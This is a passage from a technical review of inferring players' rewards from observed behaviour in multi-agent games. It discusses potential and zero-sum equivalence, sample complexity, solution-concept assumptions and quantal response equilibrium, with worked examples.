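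Monderer and Shapley also gave a test for whether a two-player game is a potential game. The players switch actions in turn around a loop of four cells in the payoff table, ending where they started, and each switch changes the payoff of the player who makes it. The game is a potential game if these changes add up to zero for every such loop. In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from mutual cooperation, the row player gains 2 by defecting and the column player then gains 1 by defecting. The row player then loses 1 by going back to cooperation and the column player loses 2 by doing the same, so the total is zero.

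The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes also pass the test, as does any two-by-two game in which the players' positions mirror each other. In the battle of the sexes, we can add 1 to each player's reward whenever the other player goes to their own preferred event.

| Row player, column player | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opera, opera | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Opera, football | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
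| Football, opera | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Football, football | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |

The couple now agree about every outcome, but their best responses and equilibria are unchanged. The same one-shot choices therefore fit both two people who disagree about where to meet and two people who each enjoy seeing the other go to the event the other prefers.

Matching pennies fails the test. If the loser pays the winner 1, the loser can gain 2 by switching their coin, which makes the other player the loser. After four such switches the coins are back where they started, and the gains add up to 8. In a team game the common payoff would have to rise with each switch and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Changing the units of either player's payoffs would not change this, because every switch would still be a gain.

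An observer can therefore detect some conflicts of interest from behaviour, but equilibrium play alone may not reveal them. Both players in matching pennies randomise evenly, and so do two drivers approaching head-on if they play the mixed equilibrium of their game, even though it is a team game. To tell the games apart, the observer has to see how each player responds when the other favours one side. In the driving game, either player would choose the same side, while in matching pennies one of the two would choose the opposite side.

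Hwang and Rey-Bellet carry out the corresponding analysis for zero-sum games. The test for a two-by-two game is to add a player's payoffs in the two cells where the actions match, subtract that player's payoffs in the other two cells, and do the same for the other player. The game is equivalent to a zero-sum game if the two results sum to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's result is 3 + 1 − 0 − 5 = −1, so the sum is −2 and the game is not equivalent to a zero-sum game. Other versions of the prisoner's dilemma are, such as one in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The table shows this game and two others strategically equivalent to it.

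| Row player, column player | Original payoffs | Subtract 2 when the other cooperates | Subtract 4 when the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1, 3 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game in the third column is zero-sum, and the one in the fourth is a team game. In all three games, defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does, so players who defect could be in a dilemma, a zero-sum game or a team game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that this ambiguity arises whenever each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the player's own action and a part that depends only on the other's. Ties aside, each player in such a game has a dominant action.

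If a game has several equilibria, that is evidence that its players have some common interest. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that when a two-player game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so the game normally has only one. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes each have two equilibria in which either player would lose by switching alone, so adding nonstrategic payoffs cannot make these games zero-sum. An observer who knows that two groups are playing the same game, and sees them settle in different equilibria of this kind, can conclude that the players are not pure rivals.

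Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that every game splits in exactly one way into a potential game and a normalised zero-sum game. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors consist entirely of the zero-sum part. The sizes of the parts are an unreliable measure of how much conflict a game contains, because they depend on the units of the payoffs, as in the split into team and zero-sum parts, and on how the game is written down. In *Decomposition of Games*, Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020) study a closely related split and show that listing one of a player's actions twice in matching pennies changes the parts, although the player has no new options. Such changes preserve the pattern of best responses, including the cycle in matching pennies, so that pattern is a safer basis for claims about conflict than the sizes of the parts.

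### Why less is hidden when actions affect the future

Behaviour in a one-shot game does not reveal the nonstrategic component, because players cannot affect what they receive from it. In a Markov game, players can often affect what they receive, because their actions change the next state, where the other players may act differently.

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is repeated with γ = 0.9 against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the player's previous action. With the original payoffs, always cooperating earns 3 per round, or 30 in total, and no other plan does better. Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 per round after that, for a total of 14. Now suppose the player receives an extra 5 whenever the partner defects. Always cooperating still earns 30, because the partner never defects, but always defecting earns 5 once and then 6 per round, for a total of 59. A patient player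 who cooperates with this partner therefore cannot have the second set of payoffs, even though the two sets are indistinguishable in one-shot play.

In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out when a nonstrategic payoff can affect the choices of a player whose rivals' choices depend on the current state, such as a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The payoff has no effect if its expected value, given how the rivals behave, is the same in every state. If the expected value differs between states, the payoff can affect choices, because the player has a reason to steer towards the states where it is higher. For example, a firm that does better when its rival stays out might accept a loss today to reach a state in which the rival is likely to stay out.

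As long as the rules for moving between states stay the same, the observer cannot rule out potential-based shaping, however the rivals behave. Liu and Lin prove that if both these rules and the rivals' behaviour vary enough, the observer can determine a player's payoffs up to a single constant added to all of them.

The effect on behaviour can still be too weak to measure. Nonstrategic payoffs influence choices only through the future, and Liu and Lin's bound on this influence is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is zero for a player who ignores the future. The influence also shrinks as the rivals' behaviour becomes more uniform. If their behaviour varies a tenth as much, the observer needs roughly a hundred times as much data, or ten thousand times as much if the payoff depends on what two rivals do in combination.

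Liu and Lin use the example of competition between American Airlines and Southwest on 241 routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarterly observations, so the data contain few cases that show what American does without it. Of the comparisons involving Southwest's presence, they chose the one the data determine best, but its range of plausible values was still 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the range to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much data. Long-run play can in principle reveal whether one airline benefits from another's absence, but this dataset contains far too little information to do so.

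### How much data it takes to estimate the set

So far the observer has known the players' strategies exactly. In practice the observer sees a limited number of actions and must estimate the strategies from them, so the feasible set is also an estimate. More data make this estimate more accurate but do not make the true set smaller. For example, the game with constant payoffs stays in the true set however long the observer watches.

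Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, found how many observations are necessary and sufficient in two-player games. Each player has n actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the players draw their actions independently from the same equilibrium in every round. The observer must return a set that is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Two sets are within ε of each other if, for every game in either set, the other set contains a game whose payoffs each differ by at most ε.

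If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed amount of data is always enough to estimate the feasible set accurately. Suppose one hunter always chooses the stag. If the partner always does too, the observer can infer that the partner likes the stag at least as much as the hare. But if the partner chooses the hare once in a million rounds, exact equilibrium requires the partner to be indifferent between them. Only the first feasible set contains games in which the partner strongly prefers the stag, yet the observer would probably have to watch for about a million rounds to notice any difference in behaviour.

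To avoid this problem, Barbara and colleagues assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability π_min. The number of observations required is then of the order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of seeing every action that the players use. If the rarest has a probability of 0.001, for example, it takes about 3,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second term is the cost of estimating how often the players choose each action, and halving ε makes it four times as large. It grows in proportion to the number of actions, even though the number of unknown payoffs grows with its square.

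The alternative is to assume that the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that nobody could gain more than some amount α by switching. A partner who chooses the hare once in a million rounds then no longer has to be indifferent, because the cost of such a rare mistake is far below α. The number of observations required is now of the order

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

when ε is small. The observer no longer needs to assume a minimum probability, but requiring the players to be ten times closer to equilibrium takes ten times as much data. It also makes a difference to what the set contains, since a larger α admits more games.

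The observer can achieve these rates by counting how often each player chose each action, treating these frequencies as the players' strategies, and returning every game in which those strategies form an equilibrium, or an approximate one if α is positive. Knowing in advance that the game is zero-sum removes many games from the set, but estimating the remaining set still takes the same order of observations.

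Markov games are harder because the observer may also have to learn how actions change the state. Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the number of samples needed for pure equilibria, assuming the observer can sample the result of any joint action in any state. The bound is proportional to the number of states times the number of joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of players. It also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which grows 10,000-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for competitive Markov games with noisy players.

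## How much does the inferred reward depend on the equilibrium assumed?

The feasible sets described so far assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Under other solution concepts, the same behaviour implies different rewards, so the choice of concept partly determines whether the players appear to be partners or rivals. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) argue that the observer must know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. They develop a separate method for each of five concepts in two-player Markov games.

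Under joint maximisation, the players choose whatever gives them the highest total payoff, even if one of them would gain by switching alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently. For both correlated and Nash equilibria, Lin and colleagues also assume that the players reach the one with the highest total payoff. An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player would be hurt if the other switched. In a coordination equilibrium, each player gets their highest possible payoff in the game.

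### One observation under five assumptions

Suppose again that the observer sees only mutual defection. The table tests three games from earlier sections against each assumption: the prisoner's dilemma, the team game made from it by adding 5 to a player's payoff whenever the other defects, and the zero-sum part of the prisoner's dilemma. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Solution concept | Condition on the rewards | Prisoner's dilemma | Team game | Zero-sum game |
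|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximisation | No cell has a higher total than (D, D) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash or correlated equilibrium | R₁(D, D) ≥ R₁(C, D) and R₂(D, D) ≥ R₂(D, C) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial equilibrium | As for Nash, and R₁(D, D) ≤ R₁(D, C) and R₂(D, D) ≤ R₂(C, D) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coordination equilibrium | Neither player has a higher payoff in any other cell | No | Yes | No |

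An observer who assumes joint maximisation or a coordination equilibrium can never conclude that the players are stuck in a dilemma, because both assumptions exclude games in which the players could do better together. Assuming an adversarial equilibrium excludes every team game in which a player would lose by switching, because the switch would also hurt the other player.

Joint maximisation restricts only the sum R₁ + R₂, not how the players divide it. The zero-sum game is consistent with the observed behaviour under this assumption because its total is the same in every cell. Any joint action that maximises R₁ + R₂ is also a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players receive R₁ + R₂. The same behaviour could therefore come from selfish players who have agreed to maximise their total, or from players who act independently but value each other's payoffs as much as their own.

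### How the five methods pick one reward

In a Markov game, the same conditions apply in every state, with R_i replaced by

Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′).

This is what player i gets if the players choose the joint action a now and then return to the observed policy. The observer knows that policy, so V_i is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Every condition is therefore a linear inequality, which a computer can handle efficiently.

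Many rewards still satisfy the inequalities. For joint maximisation and for adversarial and coordination equilibria, Lin and colleagues start from a prior guess μ_i at each player's rewards r_i and choose the feasible rewards closest to it, by minimising

½ Σ_i (r_i − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (r_i − μ_i).

The matrix Σ_i describes how uncertain each part of the guess is and which rewards should vary together. If the guess already satisfies the inequalities, as a guess of zero everywhere always does, the method returns it unchanged.

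No linear condition is known that picks out the best Nash or correlated equilibrium. For these two concepts, the method requires only that the observed policy is an equilibrium, and then maximises

V − k(y − V)

summed over states, with a penalty for non-zero rewards. V is the players' total payoff from the observed policy, y is the highest total they could reach by choosing jointly in the current state, and k is a weight set by the observer. The rule favours rewards under which the observed behaviour is good for the players. With k = 1 and before any penalty, mutual defection scores −2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0 in the zero-sum game and 12 in the team game. The Nash assumption allows all three, and the tie-break picks the team.

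The rule also requires a single best equilibrium. Lin and colleagues assume every game has one, but in the battle of the sexes the opera and football equilibria both have a total payoff of 5.

### What the grid-world tests found

Lin and colleagues tested four of the methods on a small grid where two agents try to reach home. The agents move one square at a time and bounce back if they collide. Reaching home earns 1 and ends the game, so both agents have a reason to hurry. In the coordination test, they earn nothing unless they arrive together. The researchers computed the policy that each solution concept prescribes, then gave the exact policy and the rules of movement to the method that assumes the same concept. They also ran an older method that always assumes a Nash equilibrium, and a single-agent method that treats the other player as part of the environment. The table gives the error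 in the recovered rewards, where zero is perfect.

| How the agents played | Matching method | Older Nash method | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximisation | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |

A second grid, with a shared home and barriers that blocked some moves, gave similar results. The matching methods work under these conditions, but the table does not measure how much a wrong assumption about the equilibrium affects the results. The older Nash method did no better on agents in a Nash equilibrium than on joint maximisers, so its errors must come largely from how it picks a reward, not from the solution concept. Lin and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results for the Nash and correlated methods partly to strong prior information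 and exact policies. When they substituted random play for the policy in just one of the first grid's 72 states, the error of the Nash method rose from 0 to 0.052. With random play in 15 states, it was 0.117.

One test of the adversarial method used a simplified football match. The players were playing a zero-sum game, but the method assumed only an adversarial equilibrium. An agent trained on the inferred rewards then played 5,000 matches against one that knew the true rewards. With the vaguest prior, which included only the assumption that having the ball is good, it won none and lost between 32% and 58%, depending on how often collisions changed possession. When the prior also included the assumptions that the value of a shot depends only on where the shooter stands and that goals come from directly in front of the net, the two agents were evenly matched. Both cases used the same solution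 concept, so the improvement came entirely from the prior.

### Predicting behaviour without naming a reward

To predict what the players will do, an observer may not need to choose a reward. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a method called inverse correlated equilibrium, and a longer version (2013) extended it to games whose payoffs vary with circumstances.

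The method uses regret, the average amount a player would gain by following a different rule, such as going whenever the signal says to wait. In the example of two cars at a junction, with the simulator's rewards, if a traffic light lets each car go first half the time, a driver told to wait expects 1.8 and would get −4 by going. Each driver is told to wait half the time, so the regret for ignoring a red light is half of −5.8, or −2.9. A driver told to go expects 2 and could get at most 1.8 by waiting, so the regret for ignoring a green light is at most half of −0.2, or −0.1. Neither regret is positive, so obeying the light is a correlated equilibrium.

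An observer who does not know the payoffs cannot calculate these numbers, but may know which features matter, such as travel time and fuel. Waugh and colleagues assume that a player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. A player's regret for a deviation f is then w · r_f, where r_f lists the average change that f would make to each feature. The observer can calculate r_f from the recordings without knowing w.

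The predicted behaviour must have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever w is. In the simplest version, it matches the observed r_f for every deviation. Many patterns of behaviour do this, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, the most evenly spread. It gives each joint action a a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ_f θ_f · r_f(a)),

where r_f(a) is the change in features that f would cause at a, and θ_f is a list of fitted weights. Each θ_f looks like a set of reward weights, but there is one for every deviation, so the method does not yield a single reward. It guarantees instead that if no deviation would have gained the real players more than some amount ε, none would gain them more than ε under the predicted behaviour, although the observer never learns their true weights.

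Regrets compare the payoffs of a player's own actions, so any part of the payoff that those actions do not affect cancels out. Regrets also cannot be used to tell whether the players have settled on a good equilibrium or a bad one. Waugh and colleagues met this problem when they simulated seven drivers, each choosing among four routes home. The drivers followed a correlated equilibrium that maximised their total payoff, and their method could not reproduce that equilibrium exactly. The method still came close to its best performance after 16 observations, whereas counting how often each of the 16,384 outcomes occurred took about 10,000 observations to overtake it. The method can preserve the total payoff if its prediction also matches each player's average features.

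The method also predicted behaviour in games outside its training data. After the researchers added a new road to the simulation, its prediction error was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a standard regression, about 2.7 for the drivers' true behaviour and 6.8 for random guessing. On real data, the researchers predicted when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Adding regrets to a regression raised its improvement over a simple baseline from 2.6% to 6.3%. All of the gain came from predicting which chain would act, not whether any would. This is good evidence that the chains respond to one another, but it does not show what they want.

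### Mistaking a population for a team

Mean-field games show more directly how assuming the wrong solution concept can distort the inferred reward. They model very large populations of identical agents, each of whom responds to the population's overall distribution, called the mean field, instead of to individuals. A self-interested agent takes the mean field as given because one agent cannot change it, whereas a team chooses a policy for everybody and accounts for that policy's effect on the mean field.

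Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, examined an earlier method that treats the whole population as one decision-maker. They showed that this is valid only if the agents are fully cooperative. One of their test cases, a market in which firms invest in product quality, makes the problem easy to see. Quality runs from 0 to 9, and in each period a firm receives

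0.03 × own quality − 0.2 × average quality − 0.2 if it invests.

A firm that raises its own quality by one level gains 0.03 in every later period. If all firms do so, each gains 0.03 but loses 0.2. Self-interested firms with enough time ahead still invest in quality, although they would all be better off if none did. An observer who assumes the firms act as a team would wrongly conclude that investing benefits them as a group.

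Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own, which infers the reward of an individual agent. After changing the rules of each game, they computed the best policy for the group under the inferred reward and measured its distance from the best policy under the true reward. In the investment game, the distance was 1.13 for the team method and 0.31 for the individual one. In a game about the spread of malware, the distances were 1.47 and 0.41. The two methods were much closer in a version of rock-paper-scissors, at 7.55 and 7.09. Payoffs in the investment game also differed little, at −35.9 for the team method and −35.5 for the individual one, compared with a best possible payoff of −35.1.

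Even a correct assumption of self-interest does not determine the whole reward. The penalty for average quality is a nonstrategic component, so its size cannot be inferred from the firms' behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove only that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among those that fit the behaviour. The individual method's success at finding the group's best policy in this game must therefore depend partly on which of those rewards its algorithm happens to select.

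*Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) assumes that a population is cooperative and infers its costs. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) use a model with a parameter that runs from self-interest to full cooperation. They infer both this parameter and the agents' cost of labour from noisy observations, so they don't have to assume a degree of altruism, though they still have to assume the form of the model.

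### Can the solution concept itself be tested?

Lin and colleagues' observer sees one policy in one game. An observer with data from many games whose payoffs vary in known ways can sometimes test the solution concept. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) begins with a case where this is impossible. Two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing, one that enters alone earns η minus its cost, and one that enters alongside its rival earns minus its cost, which can be negative. The firms know η and both costs, but the observer knows none of these.

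Let η be the amount a firm loses if its rival also enters the market. When both firms' costs lie between 0 and η, each wants to enter only if the other stays out. In a pure Nash equilibrium, exactly one firm enters, whereas cautious firms that guard against the worst case both stay out. Suppose that costs follow a standard normal distribution and that cautious firms have η = 1. Both firms then enter 25% of markets, only one enters 61%, and neither enters 14%. Nash players with η = 0.315 produce the same frequencies if the more profitable firm enters whenever either could. The observer's estimate of η therefore differs threefold between the two assumptions.

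The two assumptions can also lead to opposite advice. Suppose a government pays the first firm 0.5 for entering markets that its rival stays out of. The share of markets that nobody serves falls from 14% to 8% if the firms are Nash players, but rises to 16% if they are cautious. It rises because the payment makes the first firm a possible entrant in more markets, and its rival stays out for fear of meeting it there.

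Kashaev and Salcedo prove that the observer can tell such solution concepts apart under fairly demanding assumptions. Each firm needs an observable characteristic, perhaps an airline's distance from the market, that affects only its own payoff and can take any value, however extreme. These characteristics and the hidden costs may influence choices only through payoffs. Any two otherwise similar markets with the same payoffs must therefore have the same probability of each outcome, though the firms may still, for instance, select the equilibrium in which the more profitable firm enters. The hidden costs must follow a normal distribution, or one with similar properties. The firms must never choose an action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would rule out.

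When one firm's characteristic takes an extreme value, its choice is practically certain, so the observer can see how the other firm responds to that choice. After working out the payoffs this way, the observer can use the remaining variation to learn what firms do when several outcomes are possible, and check whether those choices are Nash equilibria. This check generally fails without the assumption that characteristics affect behaviour only through payoffs, even if the observer knows every payoff exactly, as in a laboratory.

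Kashaev and Salcedo extend the theorem beyond Nash equilibrium to firms that maximise their joint profit and to firms that guard against the worst case. The observer can tell which of the three rules the firms follow, but under either alternative to Nash equilibrium, the data no longer determine exactly how much each firm's entry affects the others. The model also assumes that a firm outside the market earns nothing, regardless of what its rival does. This sets the nonstrategic component to zero, so the test cannot show whether a firm benefits when its rival stays away.

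A less formal approach is to fit several solution concepts and see which predicts behaviour best. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared a method that assumes correlated equilibrium with one that assumes players respond noisily to the last joint action. When simulated drivers' choices came from an exact correlated equilibrium, the correlated-equilibrium method recovered the weights in the drivers' payoffs with an average error of 0.017, against 0.043 for the noisy-response method. When drivers acted independently in a traffic simulator, the correlated-equilibrium method no longer matched their behaviour well, while the noisy-response method predicted 72.6% of choices correctly.

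This comparison requires games with two players, two actions each, and payoffs that are weighted sums of known features. The correlated-equilibrium method also requires that no action be dominated, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Even when a method predicts behaviour well, this is weak evidence that the rewards it inferred are correct. In the simplest test, a game of chicken, the frequencies of the four outcomes give only three independent numbers. The correlated-equilibrium method fits four payoff weights and a mixture of five equilibria to those three numbers, so many combinations of weights and mixtures can fit equally well.

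Another option is to measure how far the behaviour is from a Nash equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, add up what each player could gain by switching alone,

Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, x̂_−i; θ) − U_i(x̂; θ)],

where x̂ is the observed behaviour and θ the unknown weights in the players' payoffs U_i. They choose the θ that makes this loss smallest on average. It is zero only if every observation is an exact Nash equilibrium. Their method assumes that payoffs are linear in θ, that each player's payoff is concave in their own action, and that the observer fixes the overall scale of θ, since otherwise zero weights would always win.

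They tested the loss on 50 simulated games, each with 20 firms choosing how much to sell in a network of seven markets. With almost exact data, their method predicted equilibria as well as a standard method that checks whether small changes in output would raise profits. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the firms' output, the standard method's errors rose sharply, and in very noisy data, more observations made them worse. The new method's errors rose only gradually, and more data reduced them. But every firm in these simulations was in a Nash equilibrium before the researchers added noise, so the results do not show what happens when the solution concept is wrong. Feik and colleagues also note that a wrong θ can still produce perfect predictions.

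A large loss could mean that the players are not in a Nash equilibrium, or that the observer has left out something the players care about. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two cooperators could gain 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation has a loss of 4 if both players are selfish. If each player's reward also includes the other's payoff with an altruism weight of at least 2/3, the loss is zero and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

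## Does assuming noisy players remove the ambiguity?

If players never make mistakes, we can infer only that an action nobody chooses was no better than the chosen one. If players sometimes choose worse actions, but choose an action less often the worse it is, we can also infer how much worse each action is from how often they choose it. This rules out many rewards, but most payoffs remain undetermined, and the game can still have several equilibria.

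### Logit quantal response equilibrium

The standard model of such players is quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In its logit form, player i chooses action a with probability

π_i(a) = exp(β U_i(a, π_−i)) / Σ_a′ exp(β U_i(a′, π_−i)),

where U_i(a, π_−i) is the expected payoff from a, given how the others actually play. The precision β sets how sharply the player favours better actions. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player approaches an exact best response. The players are in equilibrium when the formula holds for all of them at once, so each responds noisily to the noisy play of the others.

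In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the other player defects with probability q, the expected gain is 2 − q, so in equilibrium q = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2 − q))). Both players defect about 77% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 3.

There are two common ways to derive the logit formula. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, assume that players misjudge the cost of each action by a random amount and then pick the action that looks best. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the resulting choices follow the logit formula. The other derivation has no errors. It supposes that the player maximises expected payoff plus a bonus for being unpredictable,

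Σ_a π_i(a) U_i(a, π_−i) + (1/β) H(π_i), with H(π_i) = −Σ_a π_i(a) ln π_i(a).

H is the entropy of the strategy, which is largest when every action is equally likely. At the maximum, U_i(a, π_−i) − (1/β) ln π_i(a) is the same for every action, and rearranging this gives the logit formula. A logit QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of an entropy-regularised game, in which each player's payoff includes the entropy bonus.

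In a one-shot game, an observer does not need to know whether the randomness comes from mistakes or from the entropy bonus, but in a Markov game the difference can matter, because a player who values entropy will also seek out states that allow more of it. With ten actions, the bonus is at most ln(10)/β, or about 2.3/β, per step. If the player is only making mistakes and the observer assumes the bonus, the observer will underestimate the rewards in states where the player has many similar options.

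### From inequalities to equations

Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the denominator in the logit formula. Taking logarithms then gives

(1/β) ln[π_i(a) / π_i(a′)] = U_i(a, π_−i) − U_i(a′, π_−i).

An observer who knows β can therefore calculate payoff differences from frequencies. If a hunter with β = 1 chooses the stag 80% of the time, the stag must be worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than the hare on average. A pure Nash equilibrium would show only that the stag is worth at least as much as the hare, and a mixed one would show only that the actions in use have equal average payoffs.

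If one player has m actions and the other has n, there are m − 1 independent equations for the first player and n − 1 for the second, or m + n − 2 in total. A two-by-two game therefore has two equations for its eight payoffs, in place of two inequalities. If each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations for 200 payoffs, or for 100 payoffs if the observer knows that the game is zero-sum and so needs only one player's table.

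Mistakes are informative only if the observer sees enough of them. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than the other. A player with β = 2 chooses the worse one 12% of the time, but a player with β = 10 does so only once in about 22,000 choices. Estimating the difference in value equally accurately takes about 90 times as many observations of the second player. Too much noise is also a problem. At β = 0.1, choices are close to random, and the observer needs about 170 times as many observations as at β = 2. Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the data needed in Markov games with noisy players. It grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

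One way to make up for the shortage of equations is to reduce the number of unknowns. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* assumes a zero-sum game whose payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features, φ(a, b) · θ. If μ and ν are the two players' strategies, the equations for the row player become

Σ_b ν(b) [φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)] · θ = (1/β) ln[μ(a) / μ(1)]

for every action a other than the first, and the column player supplies similar ones. These are linear in the unknown weights θ. The observer can calculate all the coefficients from the recorded frequencies and collect them in a matrix with m + n − 2 rows and d columns. The data determine θ exactly if and only if this matrix has rank d, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. This is impossible if d is greater than m + n − 2, and it can fail even if d is small. For example, a feature with the same value in every cell produces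 a column of zeros, so its weight could be anything.

The researchers tested the method in simulations with between a thousand and a million observations. In a game with two features, where the rank condition held, the errors in the estimated weights and payoffs were roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. In a second game, with six features, where the condition failed, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium calculated from them did converge to the players' actual behaviour.

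A simulated Markov game with four states and six time steps showed a milder version of the same gap. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in predicted play fell by 66%, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, while the error in the rewards fell by only 41%, from 2.46 to 1.44.

### Which payoffs the equations determine

Freihaut and Ramponi use a stag hunt to show what noise adds. Each hunter gets 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares and 0 if they choose differently. The observer knows that the payoffs are symmetric but not their values, so there are four unknowns.

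| Row player, column player | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | A, A | C, B |
| Hare | B, C | D, D |

The first hunter chooses the stag with probability 0.78 and the second with probability 0.89. The observer also knows the hunters' noise parameters, 0.5 and 1. Freihaut and Ramponi define these as temperatures (1/β), but the probabilities fit only if they are precisions. The two equations are then

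0.89(A − B) + 0.11(C − D) = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 = 2.53,

0.78(A − B) + 0.22(C − D) = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 = 2.09.

Their solution is A − B = 2.97 and C − D = −1.03. A − B is a hunter's gain from choosing the stag over the hare when the partner chooses the stag, and C − D is the same gain when the partner chooses the hare. The true values are 3 and −1, and the errors come from rounding the probabilities.

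The result excludes the two misleading tables shown earlier, in which the gains were 2 and 1 in one table and 0 and 9 in the other. But it gives only two payoff differences, not the four payoffs. The nonstrategic component is still undetermined, which is why the prisoner's dilemma and the team game made from it have the same QREs.

Even this much depends on the assumption of symmetric payoffs. Without it, each hunter's behaviour gives one equation for two gains, so the observer learns only an average of them. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this holds generally. In a one-shot game, what the observer recovers for each action is

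Σ_b ν(b) R(a, b),

the player's reward averaged over what the other player does, up to a constant that is the same for all the player's actions. The first hunter's average reward for choosing the stag is 0.89 × 3 + 0.11 × 0 = 2.67. Rewards of 2 when the partner also chooses the stag and 8.09 when the partner chooses the hare have the same average. In a Markov game the value of future states enters the equation as well, so potential-based shaping is still possible.

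The average is enough if the reward is separable, meaning that it is the sum of a part f(a) that depends on the player's own action and a part g(b) that depends on the other player's. Because g adds the same amount to the average reward of every action, the observer can recover f up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi use this to recover rewards in zero-sum games, where the other player receives −f(a) − g(b), so the observer can recover g from that player's actions in the same way. In a general-sum game, however, g is a nonstrategic component, and the observer can learn nothing about it from one-shot play. The observer can therefore recover the whole reward this way only if they already know that the game is zero-sum.

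### Is the equilibrium unique?

Some researchers adopt QRE because they expect it to rule out multiple equilibria. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) states that the QRE of a general-sum game is unique for given rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi make the same claim, citing *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021). But Leonardos and colleagues prove uniqueness only for a class of competitive games. For other games, they prove only that a QRE exists.

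A simple counterexample is the game in which two players get 1 each if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses left with probability p, choosing left gains 2p − 1 on average over choosing right. An equilibrium in which both choose left with probability p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1))).

One solution is always p = 1/2, where the right-hand side has a slope of β/2. Up to β = 2 the slope is at most 1, and there are no other solutions. Above β = 2 there are two more solutions, so there are three equilibria. The players choose left with the same probability in every equilibrium, because if the first player chose left more often than the second, the second would have the stronger reason to choose left.

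The earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, behaves similarly. Its equation is p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(4p − 3))), where p is the probability of choosing the stag.

| Precision β | Matching game: probability of left | Stag hunt: probability of stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.50, 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.87, 0.97 |

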